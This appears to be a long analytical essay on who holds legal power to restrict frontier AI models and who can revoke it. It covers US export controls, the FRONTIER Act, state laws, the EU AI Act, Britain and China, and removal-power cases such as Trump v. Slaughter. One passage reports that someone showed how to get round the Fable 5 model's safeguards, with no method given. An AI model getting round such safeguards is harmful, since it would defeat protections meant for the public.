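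The September accord has no chain of legal authority behind it. Six companies signed a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord does not fit Sieyès's idea of a constitution, because it sets no limits on the government and the nation took no part in making it.

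Any signatory can withdraw from the accord. The text mentions future "laws or regulations", so the companies know these might follow if they withdraw. The Federal Trade Commission may also be able to enforce some of the accord indirectly, because it can act against businesses that deceive consumers. A company that told customers it had an independent auditor when it had none would risk such action, but a company that openly abandoned the pledge would not have deceived anyone.

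Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October without stating its powers, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. The Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to a White House account, the members discussed no new laws or rules.

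They did warn the companies, in a statement Stan quotes, that late notification of incidents and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force cannot punish anyone itself, but its members can ask other officials to act, including the head of the Commerce Department.

Stan lists the commitments and deadlines that came out of meetings with the companies in December. Each company is to hire an outside auditor, and by 31 December it is to have an internal team that monitors model safety and a published plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The President can dissolve the Force at any time, which would leave no particular body to receive the companies' commitments.

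### Licensing by another name?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these pieces together give the President control over the release of frontier models "without any explicit statutory authority". He says officials set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it, all in near-total secrecy. He imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other's.

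Officials' own statements support him. In a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In July the administration gave OpenAI what *Axios* called a green light to release GPT-5.6 widely. A congressman also asked Kessler, the head of export enforcement, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order, which makes the scheme hard to call voluntary.

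The government argues that no new licensing system exists, because Congress authorised export licences in 2018 and the department required one. Officials also say the June decision was a sound use of that power. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the fault was narrow and exposed minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. Kessler said that the bureau had acted on an evaluation of the risks and that the department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, does such assessments.

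This answer covers less than the government needs, because Congress gave the department power only over what foreigners receive. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic could not tell quickly which of its customers were foreign. If the company had checked passports when people signed up, it could have complied with the letter and kept serving every American citizen and permanent resident, including any who wanted to attack a power station. An export control therefore works as a domestic safety order only when a developer cannot tell which customers are foreign, and better identity checks would end that effect.

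Without a statute, the President would have to rely on his own constitutional powers, and *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* would make that difficult. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman had his commerce secretary seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him this power, even in an emergency. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress and uncertain when Congress has been silent. A present-day government could answer that it only restricted a product, and for under three weeks, but even a smaller intrusion would need authority from Congress or the Constitution.

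Conner seems right about how the system works and partly right about the law. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. A defender of the basic-power account could go further and argue that a government facing a real catastrophe should not wait for a perfect statute. But that argument does not justify giving the power to the Commerce Secretary rather than another official, and he needs legislation to keep a private list of approved customers for weeks after the danger has become manageable.

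### What Congress might give

CAISI currently has a weak basis in law. It is part of NIST, the government's standards laboratory, and in 2020 Congress told NIST to develop voluntary standards for AI. The Commerce Department created the centre by its own decision, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it and changed its purpose in 2025.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The Under Secretary would write rules for developers' safety plans and license private organisations to assess the largest companies. Only the Secretary would hold the emergency power. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before finding that a model presents an imminent danger, but could overrule the Under Secretary. CAISSI's testers might well do the technical work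 but would still have no power to stop a model.

Obernolte's text is dated 22 July 2026 and has not become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends.

#### An emergency order, day by day

The bill would let the Secretary restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines catastrophic risk much as California does.

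Before serving a provisional order on a developer, he must normally give it notice and a chance to fix the problem, but he may skip this if he explains in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect immediately, and violating it can cost the developer $10 million a day.

The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary, or someone he chooses, then has 30 days to decide. He has to show the company everything he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. If he does nothing more, the order expires on 15 April at the latest, 45 days after he served it, and he may not issue another one on the same facts.

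To keep the model offline, he must issue a final order before then, with written findings. The order lasts 90 days. He can renew it as often as he likes, but each time he must make a new finding based on the facts at the time. He must lift the order once the danger has gone, and if the company asks him to lift it, he must answer within 14 days.

Only the federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order, and only if the order was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this standard ask whether the official had a reasonable explanation, not whether they would have made the same choice themselves. This would still be an improvement for developers, who can't challenge an export letter this way.

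Provisional orders get much less scrutiny. No court may review one until a final order follows, unless a company claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If Lutnick had imposed the 18-day controls on Fable under this bill, he could have withdrawn them in the same way without a judge ever ruling on whether he had good reason. The company would have had only a hearing before Lutnick himself or his nominee. Kant's objection to people judging their own disputes applies here, though perhaps with less force because a provisional order cannot last more than 45 days.

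#### Closing the other routes

Obernolte's most important clause may be the one that makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed on that ground by any other means would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This is close to what Locke wanted from a legislature, because a settled rule would replace a private letter.

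The clause has a gap. A future secretary could say that he was concerned about American technology being diverted to a foreign army, and that export law therefore still applied. Lutnick described the risk in those terms when he withdrew the June controls, referring to the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. The clause would cover the future secretary if imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of his reason, so a court would have to determine what his reason had been.

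The Under Secretary could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but could not lower it, so she could release companies from the law, but only Congress could bring in new ones.

The appointed official would have far more freedom over the policy's aim. The private assessors she licenses would have to judge whether a developer reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Christiano would leave that choice to citizens or their representatives, but Congress would be giving it to the official and these assessors.

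#### Anthropic's alternative

Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that, under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

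The drafts differ most on whether the developer or the government has to go to court. Obernolte's bill lets the Secretary stop a model first, leaving the developer to challenge that decision before a judge. Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government persuades a judge to stop it. This protects a company against a vindictive official, which Anthropic had reason to worry about, but it also means that a model already helping someone attack a hospital would stay online during the litigation. A judge who could issue a temporary order within hours would remove much of this difference.

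### The states

California, New York and Illinois can each regulate AI developers under their own police power, without permission from Congress. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in July. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

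These laws rely mainly on disclosure and, in Illinois, audits. SB 53 doesn't authorize California officials to shut down a model, even after an alarming incident report. The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford.

Each legislature can repeal its law. California voters can also repeal theirs directly, because the state constitution lets them propose a statute by petition and pass it at the ballot box. New York has no such procedure, and Illinois allows citizens' initiatives only on the structure of the legislature, so voters in both states would have to elect lawmakers willing to repeal the law.

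Congress can override all three laws, since federal law prevails over state law under the US Constitution. The US House bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose new duties on AI developers about outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws that don't single out developers.

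The President can't override a state law by executive order, so his administration has used the courts. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). If Congress passed a statute blocking the state laws and later repealed it, the states could usually enforce their laws again without passing them again, because they would have kept their police power throughout.

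### The European Union

Under the EU's treaties, the Union has only the powers that its member states confer on it, and they keep everything else. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the single market but does not give the Union a general power to make people safer. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a ban on most tobacco advertising because it exceeded the same power, which then had a different article number. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, areas that the member states never handed over to the Union.

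The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where national ministers sit, passed the EU's AI Act in 2024. The Act gives the European Commission the exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. No American body has as clear a statutory power to take a dangerous model off the market.

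The AI Office, which supervises models for the Commission, is part of the Commission's staff. The Commission set up the office by a decision in January 2024 and could reorganise it, but would still have the duty to supervise models.

#### What Article 97 takes back

Parliament and the Council also let the Commission change some details of the Act through "delegated acts". For example, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can change that threshold as computing gets cheaper, and can revise the other criteria for systemic risk and the list of technical documents that developers must keep.

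Under Article 97, Parliament or the Council may revoke any of these powers "at any time". Either can act alone, without showing that the Commission did anything wrong. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so absent members in effect count against revocation. The Council needs a qualified majority, which means 72 per cent of the states with 65 per cent of the population, because the Commission has not proposed the revocation. The revocation takes effect the day after publication or on a later date set in the decision. Changes the Commission has already made remain valid.

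Either institution also has two softer controls. It can block a particular change within three months of hearing about it, and can extend that period by another three months. It can also object to renewing the delegation, which runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and otherwise renews automatically for another five. A sunset clause would usually do the opposite and end the power unless someone acted to renew it.

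Article 97 is the clearest example of Rousseau's revocable commission in any of these laws, but it covers only details. The powers to inspect, recall and fine come from the Act itself. To remove them, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act together, and normally only the Commission can propose an amendment. They can ask it for a proposal but can't force it to make one. The Commission, which holds these powers, therefore controls the first step in taking them back. An American president has similar influence over the last step, through the veto. Parliament could dismiss the whole Commission, but that would be a drastic step.

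EU member states could also rewrite the treaties, but all of them would have to agree. A single country can take back the powers it gave the EU only by leaving.

#### A limit on handing power to an agency

Some people would prefer an AI regulator that is independent of the Commission's politicians. EU lawyers would respond to such a proposal by citing Meroni, a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two bodies under Belgian private law run a fund that subsidised imported scrap iron. The two bodies charged steelmakers a levy to pay for it. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for money, and the Court annulled the demand.

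The judges reasoned partly as Locke had. The High Authority could not give away powers it did not have, so the Belgian bodies had to give reasons and face judicial review, as it did. It could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" that a court could check against objective criteria. Delegating a wide discretion to make economic policy would shift responsibility to people the treaty had not chosen and upset the balance between the institutions.

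The court has since relaxed the rule somewhat. After the financial crisis, EU lawmakers let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall). Britain objected that this broke the *Meroni* rule. The court rejected the objection in 2014 because the agency could act only against a serious cross-border threat that national regulators had failed to deal with, and its bans expired after three months unless it renewed them.

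An EU agency could therefore probably suspend a dangerous AI model for a few months under tight conditions, much like the American secretary in Obernolte's bill. Its legal position would be weaker if lawmakers simply told it to decide which models are good for Europe. The AI Office doesn't face this problem because the Commission itself takes the binding decisions.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute of its own. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers created it in 2023 without asking Parliament for new powers. British government lawyers have long held that ministers may do anything a private person may do, unless a law forbids it. On that view, ministers can use money approved by Parliament to hire engineers, rent computers and test a model if its owner agrees.

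By the same reasoning, the institute has no power that a private person lacks. In 1762 the king's messengers broke into the house of a writer, John Entick, and took his papers on a warrant from a secretary of state, Lord Halifax. Entick sued them, and the chief judge, Lord Camden, found no law that allowed the warrant. When the government's side argued state necessity, he replied that the common law did not recognise that argument. If a developer refused to hand over a model today, the institute's staff could not force it to, however worried they were.

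Camden rejected a version of the basic-power account, and his judgment has shaped English law ever since. A defender of the account might say that Entick's pamphlets endangered nobody, so the claim of necessity was false. But English judges have generally wanted Parliament to decide in advance what is necessary.

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the institute still has no powers of its own. It has no statute, so ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament. This makes it easier for developers to cooperate, since the people who see their models can't fine them, but it also leaves the institute dependent on the companies' goodwill as well as the government's.

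### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China needs the fewest steps to turn a decision into an order. In 2023 it issued rules on generative AI with six other agencies, citing national laws on cybersecurity and data as their basis. The constitution says that all power belongs to the people. Formally, the National People's Congress can repeal the laws, and the State Council, the central government, can cancel the rules. In practice, the administration is also an office of the Communist Party, whose leaders can change its mandate without going through either body. On the delegation account, every step in the grant of authority is documented, but the public, which is supposed to have granted it, has no competitive election through which to take it back.

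### The powers side by side

| Body | Instrument | Coercive power | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials running the pre-release scheme | Executive Order 14409 | None | The President; Congress, by statute or through the budget |
| US Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | Can require a licence for exports, with criminal penalties | The Secretary can lift an order; Congress can amend the Act; courts can strike down an order that exceeds it |
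| CAISSI | A departmental decision, under NIST's general statutes | None | The Commerce Secretary; Congress |
| Super Intelligence Force | A presidential announcement and a charter | None of its own | The President |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | SB 53 | Mandatory reports; court-ordered penalties | The legislature or the voters; Congress can override it |
| New York's Department of Financial Services and attorney general | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Rules, mandatory reports and fines | The legislature; Congress can override it |
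| Illinois authorities | SB 315, from January 2027 | Mandatory audits from 2028 | The legislature; Congress can override it |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | AI Act, under the EU treaties | Can demand information, evaluate, restrict or recall models, and impose fines | Parliament and the Council together, normally on the Commission's proposal; either alone for delegated acts |
| UK AI Security Institute | A ministerial decision and money voted by Parliament | None | Ministers; Parliament |
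| Cyberspace Administration of China | 2023 rules under national cybersecurity and data laws | Can require a security assessment before public release | The State Council or the National People's Congress on paper; the party leadership in practice |

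## Removing the people in charge

A president who dislikes what an oversight body is doing can replace its officials without changing its mandate. This is much quicker than amending a statute, because it takes only a letter. How easy it is depends on the officials' tenure. Officials who serve at will can lose their posts for any reason or none, while those with for-cause protection can lose them only for a fault that the law recognises.

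Presidents and Congress had argued since 1789 about which kind of tenure the heads of American agencies should have. The U.S. Supreme Court settled most of the argument in the President's favour in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026.

### The chain of dependence

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could act against an AI developer for lying to its customers about outside audits. The five commissioners who run the FTC serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Under a 1914 statute, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing either of any of these. He had first nominated Slaughter himself in 2018, but he now told both commissioners that their service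 was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the US Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a President and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do this alone, so he needs officials who use his power, and this makes him responsible for what they do. Roberts concluded that a president must be able to dismiss them at will, since he cannot be responsible for people he cannot remove.

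Roberts took his model of executive accountability from James Madison, who argued in the House of Representatives in 1789 for a "chain of dependence" in which the lowest officers, the middle grade and the highest all depend on the President, "and the President on the community". For-cause protection breaks the chain, because voters can punish the President for what an official does, but the President can't fire that official without cause. Roberts also cited Alexander Hamilton's warning that people who share executive power hide one another's faults, and wrote that having one president in charge lets the people know whom to blame "and whom to fire".

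The main obstacle was a 1935 precedent about the same agency, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who had called the agency an instrument of oppression. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. A unanimous Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC used no part of the President's power, because it helped Congress by investigating ("quasi-legislative" work) and the courts by recommending remedies ("quasi-judicial" work). Congress then created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

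Roberts thought this description of the FTC was almost fictional even in 1935. The agency now enforces about 80 statutes. It writes binding rules, decides cases in its own hearings and sues companies, and in 2025 it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. The Court held in 1976 that suing to enforce the law is executive work, and conceded in 1988 that the FTC's powers were already partly executive when Humphrey was dismissed. Humphrey should therefore have lost under the test the justices used in 1935. Roberts overruled whatever remained of the decision.

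Roberts left several questions open. Congress may still create independent bodies that use no executive power, for instance to investigate a subject and report back. He did not decide whether judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court can keep their protection from removal, and he left the Federal Reserve for a separate ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds "inferior officers" to these open questions. They work under a department head or another superior, and Congress has sometimes protected them too.

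### Congress as the public's voice

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, denied that the Constitution settles the matter. The only power to remove officials that it explicitly mentions is Congress's power to impeach them. The delegates who wrote it did not discuss removal, and Hamilton told the public during ratification that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". The offices exist only because Congress creates them by law, so she saw no reason why Congress could not also set reasonable terms for holding them.

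Both sides cited the debate of 1789, when the House was setting up a department of foreign affairs. Some members thought that the Senate, which had to approve the secretary's appointment, should also have to approve his dismissal. Madison, who opposed this, prevailed, and the final bill assumed that the President could dismiss the secretary alone. Roberts took this to mean that Congress may not limit the power at all. Sotomayor replied that the members had voted only on whether the Senate should take part, and that no version of the bill prevented Congress from listing permitted grounds for dismissal. She cited a 2006 article that reached the same conclusion, written by Saikrishna Prakash, whose later work Roberts relied on.

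She seems right about the vote. Madison went further and told the House that the legislature had no right to "diminish or modify" the President's power. But he was one member, and he also said there might be strong reasons why an official who settled public accounts should not serve at the President's pleasure. Roberts answered that Madison had proposed a fixed term for that official "unless sooner removed by the President".

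Sotomayor's broader argument is that laws protecting these officials from removal are the public's decision as much as anything a president does. Congress gave this protection to the commissioners who regulated the railways in 1887. It has since passed many laws creating similar agencies, and more than a dozen presidents have accepted the arrangement. Voters elected these legislators and presidents, who repeatedly decided to keep matters such as nuclear safety and product recalls at some distance from party politics. In her view, the majority took that choice away from the public's representatives in the name of making government answer to the public.

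She accepted that officials should answer to the President, but thought continuity and impartial administration were also constitutional values. Presidents could already steer the FTC by naming its chair, influencing its budget and removing commissioners who neglected their work, and the agency's priorities changed visibly from one administration to the next. She also quoted Joseph Story, an early nineteenth-century justice, who feared that an unlimited power of dismissal would turn officials into "the mere tools and creatures of the president".

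Roberts replied that an agency protected from the President does not answer directly to the people and tends to become more obedient to Congress. He also asked where Sotomayor's principle would stop, since Congress could apply it to the Department of Commerce or most of the Department of Justice. She answered that Congress had done nothing like that in ninety years under *Humphrey's Executor*, and that courts could step in if a law kept a president from doing his own job. Her answer is reasonable, although it leaves judges to decide case by case which laws go too far.

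Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought no president would control them. Agencies can still judge cases in-house, he wrote, but the President now controls them. A company that has fallen out with the President might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not three at once. Gorsuch said electoral accountability is good but "cannot be the only thing". He wanted the courts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine more strictly, because a president could veto any attempt by Congress to take the powers back.

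### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Governors serve for 14 years, and the President may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 a housing official accused Cook of having claimed, before joining the bank, two homes at once as her principal residence to get better mortgages. Within half an hour Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and five days later he announced he had fired her. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111 years.

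Roberts also wrote this opinion, for a five-to-four majority with Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. They held that courts may review a president's reasons, that "cause" requires something substantial, and that a governor must be given an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. A social media post was not enough. Whether a reason counts as cause depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Judges must ask whether it really shows that the governor is unfit, or whether the President just wants someone "more congenial". Cook kept her post while the case continued. The justices did not decide whether the accusation was true or would justify removing her.

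The opinion gives two reasons for treating the Federal Reserve differently, history and trust. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 under directors who answered only to private shareholders, and when it chartered a second bank in 1816, the President could appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors. The generation that wrote the Constitution therefore accepted a national bank outside the President's control. As for trust, a government may be tempted to trade long-term growth for a short-term gain, and Hamilton thought that even a suspicion of political meddling would ruin a bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the appearance of independence matters as well as actual independence. The Court apparently also considered how its own rulings would look, and released the two decisions together. Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute suggested to Courthouse News, in *With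 Fed independence on the line, Supreme Court left no room*, that Roberts may have feared how markets would react if the decisions came out half an hour apart.

The two rulings are hard to reconcile. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, on the "serious tension" between them. If Madison's chain must include every official who uses executive power, it should include those who run a central bank that can seek penalties of $1 million a day. Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cook*, asked why the founders' fear of political interference should protect only the people who manage money. The historical reason is an answer to her question, since few other agencies have a predecessor from 1791. But it makes an agency's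 independence depend on what Congress happened to set up in the 1790s rather than on whether independence would be useful now.

### One vote and hundreds of questions

Roberts's theory works only if both halves of Madison's chain hold. Officials whom the President can remove at will clearly depend on him. It is much less clear that the President answers to the community for what a small technical body does, because each voter has only one vote with which to judge his whole record, including taxes, wars and immigration.

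The difficulty is worse than a lack of attention. Suppose five voters choose between two candidates, Grant and Hale. They disagree about taxes, immigration and the head of an AI testing office, whom Grant would fire and Hale would keep. Each voter supports the candidate she agrees with on at least two of the three issues.

| Voter | Taxes | Immigration | Head of the AI office | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
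| Ann | Grant | Grant | Hale | Grant |
| Ben | Grant | Hale | Grant | Grant |
| Cara | Hale | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Dev | Hale | Hale | Hale | Hale |
| Eve | Hale | Hale | Hale | Hale |

Grant wins by three votes to two and fires the head of the office, as promised. But three of the five voters wanted to keep her, and majorities of three also preferred Hale on taxes and on immigration. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, after the Russian writer Moisey Ostrogorski. It arises here even though every voter is fully informed and gives each question equal weight, while most real voters won't know that the office exists.

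Voters also cannot always vote a president out. The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so when Trump fired Slaughter two months into his second term, voters could only punish his party for it at the next election.

Defenders of the majority can reasonably reply that voters have some control over a body if they know whom to punish when it fails, even if they never instructed it in advance. If a testing office approves a model that then helps someone poison a city, a president who could have fired the office's head at any time can't claim he was powerless to act. That gives him, and a party that hopes to keep the White House after him, a reason to watch the office before anything goes wrong. With for-cause protection, he could blame officials his predecessor chose, and they could blame Congress for their budget. The paradox also weakens Sotomayor's position,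 because voters choose members of Congress on hundreds of questions too. A senator's vote for an independent agency isn't much better evidence of what the public wants than a president's decision to fire its head.

This reply works well for a visible disaster but badly for the most likely failures in AI testing. The tests are often classified, and if an office goes easy on a company whose owner is close to the President, there may be no victims for years and nothing for voters to notice. Meanwhile, every official in the office can see what happened to a colleague who was strict. In such a case, the power to dismiss officials at will gives the President much control over the office and voters almost none.

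Requiring the President to show cause would help voters because he would have to say publicly what the official had done wrong. Trump told Slaughter only that she did not fit his priorities, which gives voters very little to judge, but he accused Cook of something specific that people can check. A law could require written reasons for every dismissal and still let the President dismiss whomever he likes. Such a law might survive *Slaughter*, though the Court has not ruled on it, and it would somewhat strengthen Madison's second link.

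### An AI commission with five seats

Suppose Congress creates a Frontier AI Commission modelled on the old FTC. Its five members serve seven-year terms, no more than three may belong to the same party, and the President may remove them only for cause. The commission can write testing rules and order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model.

A new president takes office when the commission has three members from the other party and two from his own. The commission orders a developer to withdraw a model, and the developer's chief executive, a friend of the President, complains to him. The President fires the three commissioners from the other party. They sue and almost certainly lose, because writing rules and giving orders to private companies are executive work under *Slaughter*. The court would probably strike out only the clause that limits removal to specified causes and leave the rest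 of the Act in force, as the Supreme Court has done with similar laws.

The party-balance rule is still in force, but it doesn't protect the order. It forbids the President to appoint a fourth member from his own party, but he can leave the three seats empty, and the remaining two commissioners can withdraw the order. They must give reasons that could stand up in court if anyone affected can sue. Sotomayor cited the FTC as proof that the party-balance rule is ineffective, since the agency had two commissioners after the dismissals, both Republicans. The seven-year term still limits how long a commissioner can serve, but it no longer guarantees that she can finish it.

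Congress can make such a purge less useful. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorums, which stop a body from acting with too few members present, and supermajority votes, which can force the larger party to win over someone from the smaller one. Suppose the Act requires four votes for any decision. The President can still fire the three commissioners, but the two who remain cannot withdraw the order. They also cannot make any other decision, including one to stop the next dangerous model.

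Who gains from a paralysed commission depends on whether developers need its approval before releasing a model. If they may release a model unless the commission objects, a president can free them all from its control by firing two commissioners. If they need approval first, the same dismissals would block every new model in the country, and the companies would quickly press the president to fill the seats. Requiring approval in advance therefore protects the commission from a purge better than any tenure clause now can. It also has serious drawbacks, because harmless models would have to wait too, and a president who wanted to hurt the whole industry could do it by appointing nobody.

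Under the delegation account, a president who fires commissioners and leaves their seats empty has only used a power the Constitution delegates to him. The basic-power account gives a reason to object, because people still need protection from dangerous models and nobody can provide it. The Senate could cause the same harm by refusing to confirm replacements.

Congress could still bar the President from firing the body's head without cause if the body had no power to give orders. An institute that tested models with the developers' consent and reported its findings to Congress would probably not use executive power, so its director could have a long, protected term. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already works in roughly this way. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be fired by the President. This arrangement would protect the people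 best placed to say that a model was dangerous, but the President could still fire the official with the power to stop it.

The commission shouldn't count on the Federal Reserve's exception, even though the argument from trust fits an AI regulator well. People would have little trust in a model's safety certificate if they suspected that the President's friends got one more easily, and foreign governments would have the same doubt. But the argument from history doesn't fit, because the early Congresses created no independent inspector of dangerous machines. The Congressional Research Service's note on *Cook* suggests that judges may look for founding-era precedents when they consider other agencies.

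Jay Obernolte's bill, the FRONTIER Act, avoids the problem by promising no independence. The Commerce Secretary would hold the emergency power, and the President can already fire the Secretary at will. The Under Secretary for AI Security would report to the Secretary and would probably be an inferior officer. An 1886 precedent might let Congress protect the Under Secretary from dismissal, but *Slaughter* has made that precedent less secure. Protection would not achieve much anyway, because the Secretary could still ignore the Under Secretary's advice about a dangerous model.

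### Brussels and London

The European Parliament can dismiss the European Commission only as a whole, whereas an American president can remove one official and leave the rest. A motion of censure needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all 720 members. If it passes, all 27 commissioners must resign, even those whose portfolios don't cover AI. Parliament has never passed a motion of censure. In July 2025 a motion against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission failed, with 175 votes in favor and 360 against.

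The European Parliament's threat to dismiss the whole Commission has worked once. In 1999 independent experts reported on fraud and favouritism in the Commission. They found, among other things, that Édith Cresson, the commissioner for research, had given her dentist a job as a scientific adviser. She refused to resign, and the Commission's president, Jacques Santer, had no power to make her. All 20 commissioners resigned before Parliament could vote. The member states later changed the treaties so that the president can require a single commissioner to resign. Parliament can ask the president to do this, and the president must then either do it or explain why not.

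If Parliament lost confidence in the Commission's supervision of AI models, it could put pressure on the responsible commissioner but could not remove her directly. It would have even less power over the AI Office's staff, since most are officials or contract staff who would keep their jobs even if the whole Commission were removed. Bundling is a problem at two levels, because voters choose their members of Parliament on many questions at once, and those members would then have to decide whether one badly run office justified removing the whole Commission.

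In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so a minister answers for it in Parliament. The Prime Minister can dismiss the minister at any time, and the House of Commons can bring down the government by a simple majority, as it did in 1979 by 311 votes to 310. Voters elect the Commons, so on paper the institute is accountable to them through only a few steps.

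British ministers generally can't sack civil servants over a disagreement, because permanent officials are supposed to serve governments of any party. Parliament still holds ministers responsible for what those officials do, which counts against Roberts's claim that nobody can answer for subordinates they can't remove. Roberts could reply that civil servants must follow a minister's lawful instructions, whereas an American president had no clear right to tell an FTC commissioner how to vote. That distinction is fair, but it suggests that a right to give orders could provide much of the accountability Roberts sought from the power to dismiss, and that Congress could have given presidents that right without the power to dismiss.

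Britain also has regulators that are formally independent of ministers, but this has not always kept their leaders in office. In January 2025 the government pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, because it wanted a regulator that did more for economic growth. Ministers found no misconduct and did not need a court ruling. He stepped down after they made it clear that they wanted someone else.

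## Ending or shrinking a mandate

When Marcus Bokkerink left as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, the agency kept all its legal powers. A government that objects to those powers has to end or shrink the agency's mandate. How hard that is depends mostly on who granted the mandate. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order in one line, a legislature has to pass a new law to undo an old one, and in a few places only voters can repeal a law that voters passed.

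### A duty that lasted less than fifteen months

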